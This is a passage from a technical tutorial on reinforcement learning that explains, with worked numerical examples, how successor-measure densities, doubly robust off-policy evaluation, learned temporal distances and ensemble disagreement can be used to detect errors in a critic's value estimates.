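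The value Q = F · z cannot be used to check the density. Since z is an average of r(s′)B(s′), F · z equals the average of (F · B) r, so the value and the density agree by construction. The check needs a separately trained critic for the same policy. The check is also much less independent if the value and density losses train the same networks. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) trains F and B on both the successor measure and TD errors from observed rewards to learn faster.

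The small number of dimensions also causes errors. Touati and Ollivier point out that FB treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. Suppose B is the same for s2 and g, the two states are equally common in the data, and the rewards are −1 at s2 and 1 at g. The average of rB is then zero, so FB values every state at 0, although g is worth 1. Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact FB representation of a finite environment needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. With fewer, the error in the optimal Q-values is arbitrarily large for some reward functions. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that quality depends both on d and on how well the data cover the environment.

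With a bound on the density error, a designer could work out how much of a gap to attribute to the critic. If the density for a given start is wrong by at most ε on average over the data, the value computed from it is wrong by at most ε times the largest reward. With ε = 0.05 and a largest reward of 1, a gap of 0.121 means that the critic is wrong by at least 0.071, provided the rewards are right. (Touati and Ollivier give a looser guarantee for the resulting policy, whose return falls short of the best possible by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward.) But ε is seldom known, because TD training does not measure how far the learned density is from the true one.

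Zheng and colleagues measured that distance in an environment with three states and three actions, where they could compute the true answer. After 100,000 training steps, FB's density error had levelled off at about 0.04. They trained on the exact densities, so noisy or bootstrapped targets cannot explain the remaining error. They argue that it persists because F determines the policy while the policy determines the density that F must match, and no standard proof guarantees that this loop converges. They also trained "one-step FB", which learns the density for the fixed policy that collected the data. All its error measures fell to 10⁻⁷ or below within 40,000 steps.

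The two methods learn densities for different policies, so we can't conclude from these numbers that one-step FB is better at the same task. Still, a density for one fixed policy seems safer for monitoring. The experiment also included a test that doesn't require true values. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant should change every Q-value by the same rule. FB violated this by about 10⁻⁴ and one-step FB by 5 × 10⁻⁹.

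### The backward Bellman equation

The TD update above rests on a Bellman equation for M, which in matrix form is M = I + γPM, where I is the identity matrix. Blier and colleagues show that M must also satisfy a backward version:

M = I + γMP

The forward equation adds a transition to the start of known paths, and the backward equation adds one to the end. For the entry M(s0, g), the forward equation gives 0.9 × M(s1, g) and the backward equation gives 0.9 × M(s0, s2). Both products equal 0.729 when M is correct.

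The backward equation can reveal errors that forward TD cannot. Suppose the data contain the three moves on the chain but not what happens at g, and M(g, g) starts at 2 instead of 1. Forward TD then makes every entry in the column for g twice its correct value, so M(s0, g) reaches 1.458, yet every forward TD error is zero. M(s0, s2) is still 0.81, so the backward equation gives M(s0, g) = 0.729, and the mismatch with 1.458 reveals the error without any data from g.

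This works only if the data include every way of entering g. If g could lead back to itself, the sum over its predecessors would be incomplete and a correct M would fail the test. The backward equation also has no counterpart for V or for values that assume a different optimal policy for each goal.

A designer can train M with the backward equation, so that learning M is no longer equivalent to TD on V in the tabular case. Another option is to train M with the forward equation and use the backward one only for monitoring. Blier and colleagues show that mixing the two equations in training speeds up the final stage of convergence in the tabular case when steps are very small. But if training uses the backward equation, passing the backward check means less, as with self-consistency training.

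### Evaluating a policy from logged data

The same identity helps a designer who wants to evaluate a new policy using data that another policy collected. Let J be 1 − γ times the new policy's expected return from its start states. *Beyond the Return* (2022) gives two basic formulas for it:

- From the critic: J = (1 − γ) E[ Q(s₀, a₀) ], averaged over start states and the policy's first actions.
- From the rewards: J = E_D[ w(s, a) r ], averaged over the data D.

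The density ratio w(s, a) is the share of discounted time that the new policy spends at a state-action pair, divided by that pair's share of the data. A ratio of 3 means the pair's share is three times as large under the policy as in the data. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ratio equals (1 − γ) times the successor density, averaged over the start states. The earlier check for a single state is the special case in which every episode starts in that state. With many start states, the comparison covers only their average, so an overestimate at one can cancel out an underestimate at another.

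The gap between the two formulas has a simple form if w is exact. Each of the policy's visits is either the start of an episode or the next step after another visit. For any critic q, right or wrong, this means that

E_D[ w q(s, a) ] = (1 − γ) E[ q(s₀, a₀) ] + γ E_D[ w q(s′, a′) ]

where a′ is the policy's action in s′. Moving the terms around and adding E_D[ w r ] to both sides gives

E_D[ w r ] − (1 − γ) E[ q(s₀, a₀) ] = E_D[ w ( r + γ q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ) ]

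The left side is the estimate from the rewards minus the estimate from the critic. The right side is the ratio-weighted Bellman residual, which here is the TD error averaged with the weights w. This is the earlier result for recovering a value error from Bellman errors, but the ratio allows the data to come from a different policy.

The critic with doubled values (1.458, 1.62, 1.8 and 2) illustrates the identity when the data include the reward at g and a quarter of the data come from each state.

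| State | Share of data | Ratio w | TD error | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| s1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| s2 | 0.25 | 0.324 | 0 | 0 |
| g | 0.25 | 0.2916 | −1 | −0.0729 |

J is 0.0729 when computed from the rewards and 0.1458 when computed from the critic. The first minus the second is −0.0729, which matches the sum of the last column. Dividing this by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives −0.729, the whole value error at s0 with its sign reversed.

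In a continuing task, an exact ratio averages 1 over the data if the data cover everything the policy does. Asadulaev and colleagues set the ratio to zero where there are no data, so if the policy spends 30% of its discounted time at pairs missing from the data, the correct average over the rest is 0.7. They also rescale the weights to average about 1, which stabilises their search for a good policy. For error checking, the designer should record the average before rescaling, because an average below 1 is a sign of missing data.

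### Doubly robust evaluation

Doubly robust evaluation combines a critic q and an estimated ratio ŵ by starting with the critic's estimate and adding the weighted TD errors as a correction:

J_DR = (1 − γ) E[ q(s₀, a₀) ] + E_D[ ŵ ( r + γ q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ) ]

If the critic is exact, its TD errors average zero at every state-action pair, so the correction is zero however inaccurate the ratio is. The correction equals the gap derived above if the ratio is exact, and so cancels the critic's error. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (2024) calls this property weak double robustness.

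When both are wrong, the remaining error is the average of the ratio's error times the critic's Bellman residual. Suppose that the critic values s0 at 0.85 and is right elsewhere, and that the ratio is 10% too high everywhere. On the scale of values, the estimates for s0 are:

| Estimate | Value of s0 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 0.850 | 0.121 |
| Weighted rewards alone | 0.802 | 0.073 |
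| Doubly robust | 0.717 | −0.012 |

The method also suits models whose errors shrink slowly with more data, such as neural networks, because the errors in q and ŵ are multiplied together. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard version whose error is of order 1/√n plus this product, for n transitions. With 10,000 transitions, two errors of 0.1 contribute a product of 0.01, the same size as 1/√n. This version trains q and ŵ on one part of the data and computes the correction on another, which is also good practice for an error check.

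The doubly robust estimate is guaranteed to be correct if either the critic or the ratio is exact. But it is a single number that does not show which of them is exact, or whether either is, so the estimate alone is not enough to determine whether the guarantee applies.

A designer can learn more by using the doubly robust estimate to split the gap between the weighted rewards and the critic into two parts. In the example, the weighted rewards are 0.048 below the critic. The doubly robust estimate is 0.133 below the critic, and the weighted rewards are 0.085 above the doubly robust estimate. Given enough data, any difference between the doubly robust estimate and the critic proves that the critic is wrong, because an exact critic needs no correction. Any difference between the weighted rewards and the doubly robust estimate proves that the ratio is wrong, because an exact ratio would make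 them equal for any critic. Here both are wrong and the errors partly cancel, so a threshold of 0.1 on the total gap would miss the problem, but the same threshold on the critic's part would catch it.

A difference of zero does not show that either part is correct. If g is missing from the data, the doubled critic has no TD errors, so the doubly robust estimate equals the critic's value of 1.458 for s0. The weighted rewards sum to 0 because the data contain no reward. The split assigns the whole gap to the ratio, although the critic is also wrong by 0.729.

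### Errors that the comparison catches and misses

The check works well for catching critics that extrapolate badly. Suppose a critic trained offline assigns a value of 50 to an untried action, when no reward exceeds 1 and the discount is 0.9. The density network must also extrapolate for that action, but if its output is never negative and has the correct total, the value computed from it cannot exceed 10. An ordinary FB product guarantees neither condition. Asadulaev and colleagues pass it through a function that keeps the ratio positive.

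The check also detects when a change in the reward function has left the critic out of date. Suppose the reward for being in s0, s1 or s2 drops by 0.1. The old row of M immediately gives s0 a value of 0.729 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.458, while the critic's estimate is still 0.729. With a step size of 1, TD learning would need three episodes to correct that estimate. M is valid only while the policy and the environment stay the same, so the designer should run this comparison before the policy adapts to the new reward.

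A change in the environment also makes M out of date. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) bounds the value error from learning under one set of dynamics and evaluating under another. The bound is γκ/(1 − γ)² times a limit on the size of the rewards, where κ measures the difference between the dynamics. At a discount of 0.99, the factor multiplying κ is 9,900, so a κ of 0.001 allows an error of almost ten times that limit. This is a worst case, but it means a gap after such a change is poor evidence that the critic in particular is wrong.

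Like an ensemble of critics, the comparison misses a wrong reward that both estimates use. If a faulty sensor records a reward of 0.5 at g instead of 1, the critic learns a value of 0.3645 for s0, and M gives the same value, 0.729 × 0.5. Doubly robust evaluation also gives 0.3645. Only separate information about the reward could reveal the fault.

States absent from the data can also produce false agreement. If the critic's initial value for g is 0 and the data never include g, the critic's value for s0 and the value computed from the weighted rewards are both 0. Such agreement may be common in tasks with rare rewards, since networks often start with outputs near zero.

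If a critic and a density network share an encoder (the part of a network that turns observations into features), both are affected by its mistakes. For example, if the encoder gives s0 and s1 identical features and both networks fit the average of the correct answers, the critic estimates the value of each state as (0.729 + 0.81)/2, or about 0.77. The estimate from the density network is the same. The two agree exactly, although their estimate is about 0.04 too high for one state and 0.04 too low for the other.

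Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that the encoder can damage the density while the reward estimates still look sound. They tested HILP, which predicts future features instead of a full density, on a simulated walker that had to stand. When HILP trained its encoder on camera images together with its predictions, the estimated rewards still rose with the trajectories' actual returns, but the estimated values followed the returns only weakly. The values tracked the returns closely when HILP received the walker's state directly, or when the image encoder was trained separately to predict the environment's dynamics.

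Checking the reward model alone would therefore not have revealed the problem. Sun and colleagues also show that the gap between the estimated and optimal values is at most 3/(1 − γ) times the size of the reward's description z times the largest error in the predicted features. With a discount γ of 0.99 and a z of size 1, a feature error of 0.01 allows a value error of up to 3. A better-trained shared encoder would reduce such errors, but the critic and the density would still share any that remained. Giving the density network its own encoder, trained on a different objective, takes more computation but could let the comparison detect them.

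## Checking value against distance

If the agent's only task is to reach a goal, the value of a state depends entirely on how soon the agent reaches the goal from that state. A learned distance to the goal therefore gives another estimate of the value. This estimate fixes the goal's value by construction, whereas a critic has to learn it from data.

### Value as an expected discount

Suppose that the environment pays 1 when the agent first reaches g and nothing at any other time. In the usual set-up, which *Transitive RL* (2025) describes, the agent cannot leave the goal once it arrives and collects the reward at most once. Arriving after τ steps earns a return of γ^τ, and never arriving earns 0. The value is the average return:

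V(s) = E[ γ^τ ]

Without randomness, τ always equals the temporal distance d, so V = γ^d. On the four-state chain, a distance of 3 from s0 gives a value of 0.9³ = 0.729. Conversely, d = ln V / ln γ, so a critic's estimate of 0.85 corresponds to a distance of 1.54 steps.

In *A First-Occupancy Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, Moskovitz, Wilson and Sahani (2021) learn this expected discount by TD. Their target is 1 if the agent is at g, and otherwise γ times the estimate for the next state. Because the value at g is fixed at 1, missing data there cannot distort the other estimates. Suppose a critic starts with a value of 0.5 for g and never receives the reward. Its estimate for s0 settles at 0.365, half the correct value, with no TD errors. The first-occupancy estimate reaches 0.729 from the same three moves, so comparing the two reveals the mistake. If the critic instead starts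 with a value of 2 for g, its estimate of 1.458 for s0 can be rejected without the comparison, since it implies a distance of −3.6 steps.

A designer can also test a value by counting arrivals, without learning a distance. *SUN* (2026) proves that the chance of arriving within n steps is at least V − γⁿ⁺¹, because later arrivals can add at most γⁿ⁺¹ to the value. With γ = 0.9, a value of 0.729 implies at least a 62% chance of arriving within 20 steps. If only 40% of many runs do so, the value is too high. This bound also holds in random environments.

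### Why the mean arrival time causes false alarms

Suppose the agent reaches the goal after either 1 or 9 steps, with equal probability. The true value is (0.9 + 0.9⁹)/2 = 0.644. The mean arrival time is 5 steps, which gives a value of 0.9⁵ = 0.590. A check that uses the mean would show a gap of 0.053 even if the critic and the distance were both exact. More data will not remove this gap, because it arises from early arrivals raising the true value more than equally late ones lower it.

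The mean distance is even less useful when the agent sometimes fails to arrive. If the agent arrives after one step half the time and never arrives otherwise, the mean is infinite and implies a value of 0, while the true value is 0.45. *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021) averages only over episodes that visit both states. In this example, that gives a distance of 1 and an implied value of 0.9, twice the true value.

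Mean arrival time and discounted value can also favour different policies. A policy that always arrives after 5 steps has a lower mean arrival time than one that is equally likely to arrive after 1 or 11 steps, but its discounted value is also lower, at 0.590 against 0.607. Minimising mean arrival time, an objective that *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies* (2026) studies, is therefore a different task from maximising discounted value.

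### Successor distance

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, define a distance that avoids these false alarms. For a fixed policy, their successor distance is the negative log of a ratio of two successor measures:

d(s, g) = −ln [ M(s, g) / M(g, g) ]

To visit g at all, the agent must first arrive there, which multiplies everything afterwards by γ^τ. From then on, its expected discounted number of visits is M(g, g). Hence M(s, g) = E[γ^τ] × M(g, g), and dividing by M(g, g) leaves the expected discount. This links value, density and distance:

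V(s) = M(s, g) / M(g, g) = e^(−d(s, g))

In the example where the agent arrives after 1 or 9 steps, the successor distance is −ln 0.644 = 0.44. Dividing by −ln 0.9, about 0.105, converts it to 4.18 steps. A certain arrival after 4.18 steps has the same value as the uncertain arrival, so the check no longer raises a false alarm. If the agent arrives after one step half the time and otherwise never arrives, the distance is 7.6 steps, which converts back to the correct value of 0.45.

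Dividing by M(g, g) is necessary when the agent can stay at the goal or return to it. If the agent stays at g forever, M(g, g) is 10 and M(s0, g) is 7.29, but their ratio is still 0.729. Dividing also cancels any error that multiplies both entries by the same factor. In the earlier example, missing data doubled the entire column for g, so the distance is still correct even though the density is wrong.

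Myers and colleagues also define a version that takes the smallest distance over all policies. An ordinary policy may take longer to reach the goal, so this distance gives only an upper limit on that policy's value. If the smallest distance from s0 to g is 3 steps, a critic that outputs 0.85 must be wrong whatever policy it evaluates, but one that outputs 0.6 may be correct for a slow policy.

### What the triangle inequality can reveal

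Distances to several goals must also be consistent with one another. Let V(x, y) be the value of state x when the goal is y. Under one fixed policy, the agent's first arrival at g is no later than its first arrival after passing through a waypoint w. The time from w onwards does not depend on how the agent got there, so the expected discounts for the two parts multiply:

V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g)

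Taking negative logs turns this into the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

The argument is shorter for optimal values. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) explains that the best plan through w is only one of the plans for reaching g, so the optimal distance to g can't be greater than the distance through w. Wang and colleagues also prove that optimal distances, measured as total cost, can be any quasimetric, a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but may differ between the two directions. On the chain, the distance from s0 to g is 3, while the distance back is infinite.

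If d(s0, s1) = 1 and d(s1, g) = 2, the distance from s0 to g is at most 3. An estimate of 5 breaks this bound, so at least one of the three distances is wrong. Expressed as values, the estimate for s0 is 0.590, but the other two distances imply at least 0.729.

An estimate of d(s0, g) = 1 satisfies the triangle inequality, although it raises the value of s0 from 0.729 to 0.9. The inequality sets no lower limit on this distance because no state leads to s0 and none follows g. Setting every distance to zero would also satisfy every triangle inequality, and it would give every state a value of 1. Critics tend to overestimate values, so the inequality mostly guards against underestimates, which are less common.

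The triangle inequality can sometimes catch an inflated value through an earlier state. Suppose d(s0, s1) is 1 and d(s1, g) is wrongly estimated as 1 instead of 2. While d(s0, g) is still 3, the inequality fails, because 3 is more than 1 + 1. Once bootstrapping carries the mistake back and lowers d(s0, g) to 2, the inequality holds again. Enforcing the inequality has the same effect. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) enforces it by replacing each distance with the length of the shortest route through any waypoint. This can lower a distance but never raise it, so one falsely short distance can shorten others.

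A violation can also be a false alarm if the agent uses a different policy for each goal. Suppose it goes from s0 to s1 in one step when told to reach s1, and from s1 to g in two steps when told to reach g. But when told to go from s0 to g, it takes a five-step detour that avoids s1. The distances 1, 2 and 5 are all correct for its policies, but they break the inequality. The violation shows that the agent could reach g in fewer steps, but does not prove that the estimates are wrong.

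Averaging the number of steps over successful episodes can break the triangle inequality even under one policy. Suppose an agent starting at s reaches g in two steps through w half the time, and in nine steps by another route the other half. If each distance is averaged only over episodes that visit both of its states, the distances from s to w and from w to g are both 1, but the distance from s to g is 5.5. The successor distance avoids this because it also counts the episodes that miss w.

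A designer can look for distances that are too short by comparing them with recorded paths. Wang and colleagues suggest that if the learned distance between two states is small but the agent has never observed a short path between them, the agent should go and test whether they are really close. An offline agent cannot run this test, but it can flag the distance as unsupported.

### Converting between value and steps

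A fixed gap in value can mean very different things in steps.

| Two values | Difference in steps, γ = 0.9 | Difference in steps, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 6.6 | 69 |
| 0.49 and 0.50 | 0.19 | 2.0 |
| 0.89 and 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.1 |

Far from the goal, small errors in the critic's output become large errors in the implied distance. If the true value is 0.01 and the critic is off by 0.005 in either direction, the implied distance ranges from about 40 to 50 steps. If the critic outputs zero or a negative number, the logarithm is undefined.

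For this reason, converting the distance to a value is usually safer than converting the value to a distance. It also handles goals that the agent cannot reach, which are infinitely far away. A network cannot output an infinite distance, but at 100 steps the value is already below 0.00003, so the difference from zero hardly matters.

However, a threshold in units of value misses errors in distant states. Distances of 30 and 60 steps give values of 0.042 and 0.002, which would count as agreeing under a threshold of 0.1. If the agent has to choose between distant states, such an error could send it the wrong way. A threshold on the ratio of the two values avoids this because each extra step multiplies the value by 0.9 at any distance. The designer could use a value threshold to limit lost reward and a ratio threshold to check routes over long distances.

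When an ensemble of networks estimates distance, it also matters whether the estimates are averaged before or after they are converted to values. If two networks estimate 1 and 9 steps, their average is 5 steps, which converts to 0.590. Converting each estimate first and then averaging gives 0.644. This difference produces the same false alarm as before, this time because the estimates were averaged. To compare the result with the mean of several critics, the designer should convert each distance first.

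Papers also use different reward conventions. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) gives a reward of −1 for every step before the goal and applies no discount, so the value of s0 is −3. With the same reward and a discount of 0.9, the value is −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71. The values −3, −2.71 and 0.729 all describe the same three-step path. Myers and colleagues describe their distance as equal to the arrival time when there is no randomness, but with natural logarithms the distance for s0 is 0.316, which the designer must divide by 0.105 to get 3 steps.

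### How networks learn distances

Some networks obey the triangle inequality by design. For example, a network can represent each state by a list of numbers and define the distance from x to y as the largest amount by which a number for x exceeds the matching number for y, or zero if none does. Suppose the states on the chain have these numbers:

| State | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
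| s0 | 3 | 0 |
| s1 | 2 | 10 |
| s2 | 1 | 20 |
| g | 0 | 30 |

The first column gives a distance of 3 from s0 to g, and the second gives a distance of 30 back. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the metric residual network (MRN), which adds a symmetric distance to an asymmetric part. *NFTR* (2026) points out that such networks satisfy the inequality before training, so the inequality can serve as a test only for distances from other networks.

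The architecture alone does not make the distances accurate, so quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), the method of Wang and colleagues, adds two rules. First, the distance across a recorded transition must not exceed that transition's cost. Second, training makes the distances between states as large as the first rule allows, which excludes the solution with zero distance everywhere. On the chain, the three moves limit d(s0, g) to at most 3, and the second rule raises it to 3. The researchers compare this to pulling on the ends of a physical chain until its links stop it from stretching further.

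QRL therefore tends to produce distances that are too long when the data lack the best route. *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a related guarantee for its own method. Under assumptions about accuracy and coverage, the learned distance is, with high probability, at most 1 + ε times the true cost. If ε is 0.1, a true distance of 3 becomes at most 3.3, which lowers the value from 0.729 to no lower than 0.706. Distances that are too long should work well for checking a critic whose values are too high, because the two errors widen the gap instead of cancelling, although some gaps will come only from missing routes.

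This reasoning assumes a deterministic environment, as QRL does. If the agent sometimes reaches the goal in 1 step by luck, QRL's first rule caps the distance at 1 as though the agent could choose that outcome. In the example with 1 or 9 steps, the distance would then imply a value of 0.9 instead of 0.644, which would agree with an overoptimistic critic's estimate.

Myers and colleagues instead learn the successor distance by contrastive classification, as in the density check. The classifier's score for a pair is c(g) − d(s, a, g), where d is a quasimetric network and c accounts for how often g appears in the data. After training, they keep only d. Like the density classifiers, this one-step method avoids bootstrapped targets but describes only the policy that collected the data.

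Their two-step version first trains ordinary contrastive features and then trains a separate quasimetric network to match the distances they imply. This version has an advantage for error checking because the first distances do not have to obey the triangle inequality, so the designer can test whether they do before the second network hides any violations.

### Better learning is not error detection

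Most experiments with these distances measure how often the agent reaches its goals. On a two-dimensional navigation task that required joining parts of different recorded paths, the successor distance helped the agent reach about 80% of randomly chosen goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. In the largest maze for a simulated four-legged robot, with the more varied dataset, the one-step method succeeded in 74.5% of attempts, compared with 54.1% for contrastive learning without a quasimetric and 51.5% for QRL.

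Temporal metric distillation (TMD), a 2025 method by Myers and colleagues, starts from the successor distance and adds a Bellman-like condition on each transition, with the aim of learning distances for the best policy instead of the one that collected the data. The table shows success rates in percent. In the "teleport" mazes, some moves have random outcomes. CMD is a version of the 2024 method, and GCIVL learns goal values without a quasimetric.

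| Task | TMD | CMD | QRL | GCIVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze, joining paths | 37.3 | 29.0 | 18.4 | 18.5 |
| Ant, teleport maze, exploratory data | 49.6 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 32.0 |
| Point, teleport maze, joining paths | 29.3 | 15.7 | 8.6 | 44.4 |

QRL's low scores in the teleport mazes are consistent with its assumption that moves are deterministic. But CMD, whose distance is well defined even when moves are random, also failed in one of these mazes, and GCIVL did best in the other, so a valid definition of distance is evidently not enough for good performance.

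Success rates are also a poor measure of how accurate the values are. Wang and colleagues show this on MountainCar, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill. They divided the car's positions and speeds into a 160 × 160 grid to calculate the true distances. The table gives normalised scores (100 is the best possible) for agents that had to reach nine different states.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
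| QRL | 85.6 |
| Q-learning with a quasimetric network | 85.5 |
| QRL with a symmetric distance | 73.3 |
| Contrastive learning | 53.8 |
| MSG, the ensemble method, retrained for many goals | 37.8 |
| Q-learning | 22.1 |

QRL and Q-learning with a quasimetric scored almost the same, but maps of their values showed that Q-learning missed details that QRL captured. An agent can choose good actions with inaccurate values as long as it ranks the actions correctly. On another set of mazes, QRL averaged 142 with two critics, while MSG averaged 106 with 64. This shows that a quasimetric can make learning more efficient than a large ensemble does, but it doesn't show that a quasimetric is better at identifying wrong values.

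Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, also compared learned distances with true ones. They trained a successor distance on 100 random episodes of 50 steps in a spiral maze. The learned distances from one state closely matched the true ones, while two other similarity measures did not. The comparison was visual and covered one small maze. Their main experiments rewarded the agent for visiting states far from those it had already seen in the episode. In the hardest grid task, the agent learned about twice as fast as with the strongest alternative method, which is evidence of better exploration.

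None of these studies used the gap between a critic's value estimate and a distance to flag errors, or measured whether that gap was larger where the critic was wrong. The maps from MountainCar and the spiral maze suggest that learned distances can be accurate enough for such a check. It is not yet known how many errors the check would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

### Checking order and symmetry

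A method with a similar name regularises values without using distances. *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Fang and Lan, 2026) uses "geometric coherence" to mean that values follow a learned order and learned symmetries. Its method, GCR-RL, uses TD errors to propose rankings between similar states. It accepts the most confident proposals first and skips any that would create a loop, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. One extra loss penalises values that violate the accepted rankings, and another penalises differences between situations that appear to be mirror images or otherwise equivalent.

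Such a condition can reveal a state whose value is out of order, but it can't detect values that are wrong only in scale. On the chain, the true values and the doubled ones both rise from s0 to g, so both pass. The rankings also come from the critic's own TD errors, so an inaccurate critic can produce a wrong order.

The experiments covered grids, Atari games and a small task with artificial loops. They measured learning speed, final return and stability across seeds. The paper reports gains over strong baselines and smaller Bellman residuals, but the comparison of BRM and FQE showed that smaller residuals do not necessarily mean smaller value errors. The main experiments did not test whether violations of the order predict wrong values.

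### Tasks with other rewards

The conversion from distance to value works when the only reward comes on first arrival at the goal. If that reward is 5, the value is multiplied by 5, but the formula fails when there is a second reward. If s1 on the chain also pays 0.2, the correct value of s0 is 0.729 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.909. This converts to a distance of 0.9 steps, so comparing it with the true distance of 3 would flag a correct critic.

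If the agent can collect each state's reward only once, a policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the expected discount at first arrival. Moskovitz and colleagues tested this on a version of MountainCar where the agent had to choose the policy that reached a goal soonest. Estimates that counted repeated visits were far too high, because they gave extra value to policies that lingered near the goal. Estimates from first arrivals nearly matched the true values. This is one of the few direct comparisons with true values, but the overestimates came from using the wrong formula for the task rather than from failed learning.

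When the agent can collect rewards repeatedly, the value depends on the number of visits as well as the first arrival. The calculation must then multiply each discount by M(s′, s′), the expected number of visits after arriving at s′. This gives M(s, s′), so the calculation becomes the density check.

Distance still gives a useful bound if no reward is negative. Under one policy, the value of s must be at least the value of reaching any other state w and continuing from there:

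V(s) ≥ e^(−d(s, w)) × V(w)

Suppose the critic values s0 at 0.729 and s2 at 1.2, and the distance between them is 2 steps. The value of s0 should then be at least 0.9² × 1.2 = 0.972, so either a value or the distance is wrong. The bound can compare states many steps apart without using the critic's estimates for the states between them. It fails if the agent may receive a negative reward on the way. For example, if the correct value of s2 is 0.9, the bound requires a value of at least 0.729 for s0, but a reward of −0.2 at s1 lowers the correct value of s0 to 0.549.

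The triangle inequality does not help with an arbitrary reward function either. Wang and colleagues point out that the optimal values for a single task can be any function of the state, and the quasimetric structure appears only across many goals. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) warns that quasimetric methods can be sensitive to a mismatch between the assumed structure and the task. In a task with general rewards, a designer could train a separate set of goal-reaching values and check those, but even if they passed, that would not show that the main critic is right.

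## Using disagreement to update the policy and choose actions

An agent can avoid a flagged action, try it to collect the missing data, or hand control to a safer policy. It can also make a smaller change to its policy or plan a route around the uncertain states. The best response depends mainly on whether the agent can learn from a mistake and whether the consequences of that mistake would be acceptable.

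### Seeking or avoiding disagreement

Many agents score each action by

score = mean + β × standard deviation

and take the action with the highest score, where the mean and standard deviation are over the critics. A positive β makes the rule optimistic, so the agent favours actions on which the critics disagree. A negative β makes it pessimistic.

Optimism suits exploration because acting on an overestimate produces the data that correct it. A pessimistic agent avoids actions that its critics underestimate, so it never collects the data that would correct those estimates. Pessimism is still the better choice when the agent learns offline and cannot try actions, or when a single failure would do too much harm.

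Suppose an agent has two critics and a choice of three actions. The standard deviations use the number of critics as the divisor.

| Action | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Mean | Mean − SD | Mean + SD | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| b | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| c | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.945 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

If only a and b are available, ranking them by the mean selects b, while ranking them by the mean minus the standard deviation selects a, which is better by 0.03. Any penalty above a quarter of a standard deviation is enough to change the choice from b to a.

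Once c is available, the pessimistic rule picks c, and the true value of its choice drops from 0.78 to 0.40. Both critics overestimate the value of c by more than 0.5, but their estimates differ by only 0.01. The rule would pick c over a at any penalty size, because the estimates for c have both a higher mean and a smaller standard deviation.

An online agent can recover from this. If one trial of an action is enough to correct both critics, the pessimistic agent tries c, observes 0.40 and settles on a. The optimistic agent tries b, then c, before settling on a, so it makes one more mistake but learns the value of b. If b were worth 1.0, only the optimistic agent would find out, and the pessimistic one would lose 0.22 every time it faced the choice. An offline agent gets no new data to correct its estimate of c, so it keeps choosing c.

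### How an actor moves towards a shared error

With continuous actions, an actor follows the slope of the score instead of comparing a few options. It moves its action in whichever direction raises the mean and lowers the standard deviation. Suppose a setting x gradually changes the action from a to c as x goes from 0 to 1, and the critics' estimates and the true value change linearly with x.

The pessimistic score then rises from 0.78 to 0.94, a slope of 0.16, while the true value falls with a slope of −0.38. With a step size of 0.5, each update moves x by 0.08, which raises the score by about 0.013 and lowers the true value by about 0.03. The actor reaches c after 13 updates. Meanwhile, the standard deviation falls from 0.01 to 0.005, so someone monitoring disagreement would think the policy was becoming more reliable.

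On a similar line from a to b, the penalty works as intended. The mean rises with a slope of 0.06, but the pessimistic score falls with a slope of −0.18, so the actor stays away from b. Training on the penalised value steers the policy away from errors the critics disagree about, but the policy can still exploit errors they share. Training this way also makes low disagreement weaker evidence that the value estimates for the policy's own actions are accurate, because the actor chose those actions partly for their low disagreement. The risk of exploiting shared errors grows with the number of actions the actor can search through.

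### What exploration costs the individual critics

Bootstrapped DQN explores by following a different critic in each episode, which uses the critics' disagreement without computing a score for it. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) found in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* that this can make the individual critics worse. They trained ensembles of ten on 55 Atari games, with 200 million frames and five seeds per game. Each member had its own network and TD target, but all ten learned from everything the ensemble collected. They compared these ensembles with a single Double DQN agent trained on the same amount of data.

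The researchers tested individual members by letting one randomly chosen member act in each evaluation episode. The members did worse than the single agent in most of the games and in three of four simulated robot tasks. Letting the ten members vote on each action often made up for the loss. In most games where the voting ensemble beat the single agent, its individual members did significantly worse than that agent, so most of the gain came from voting rather than better exploration.

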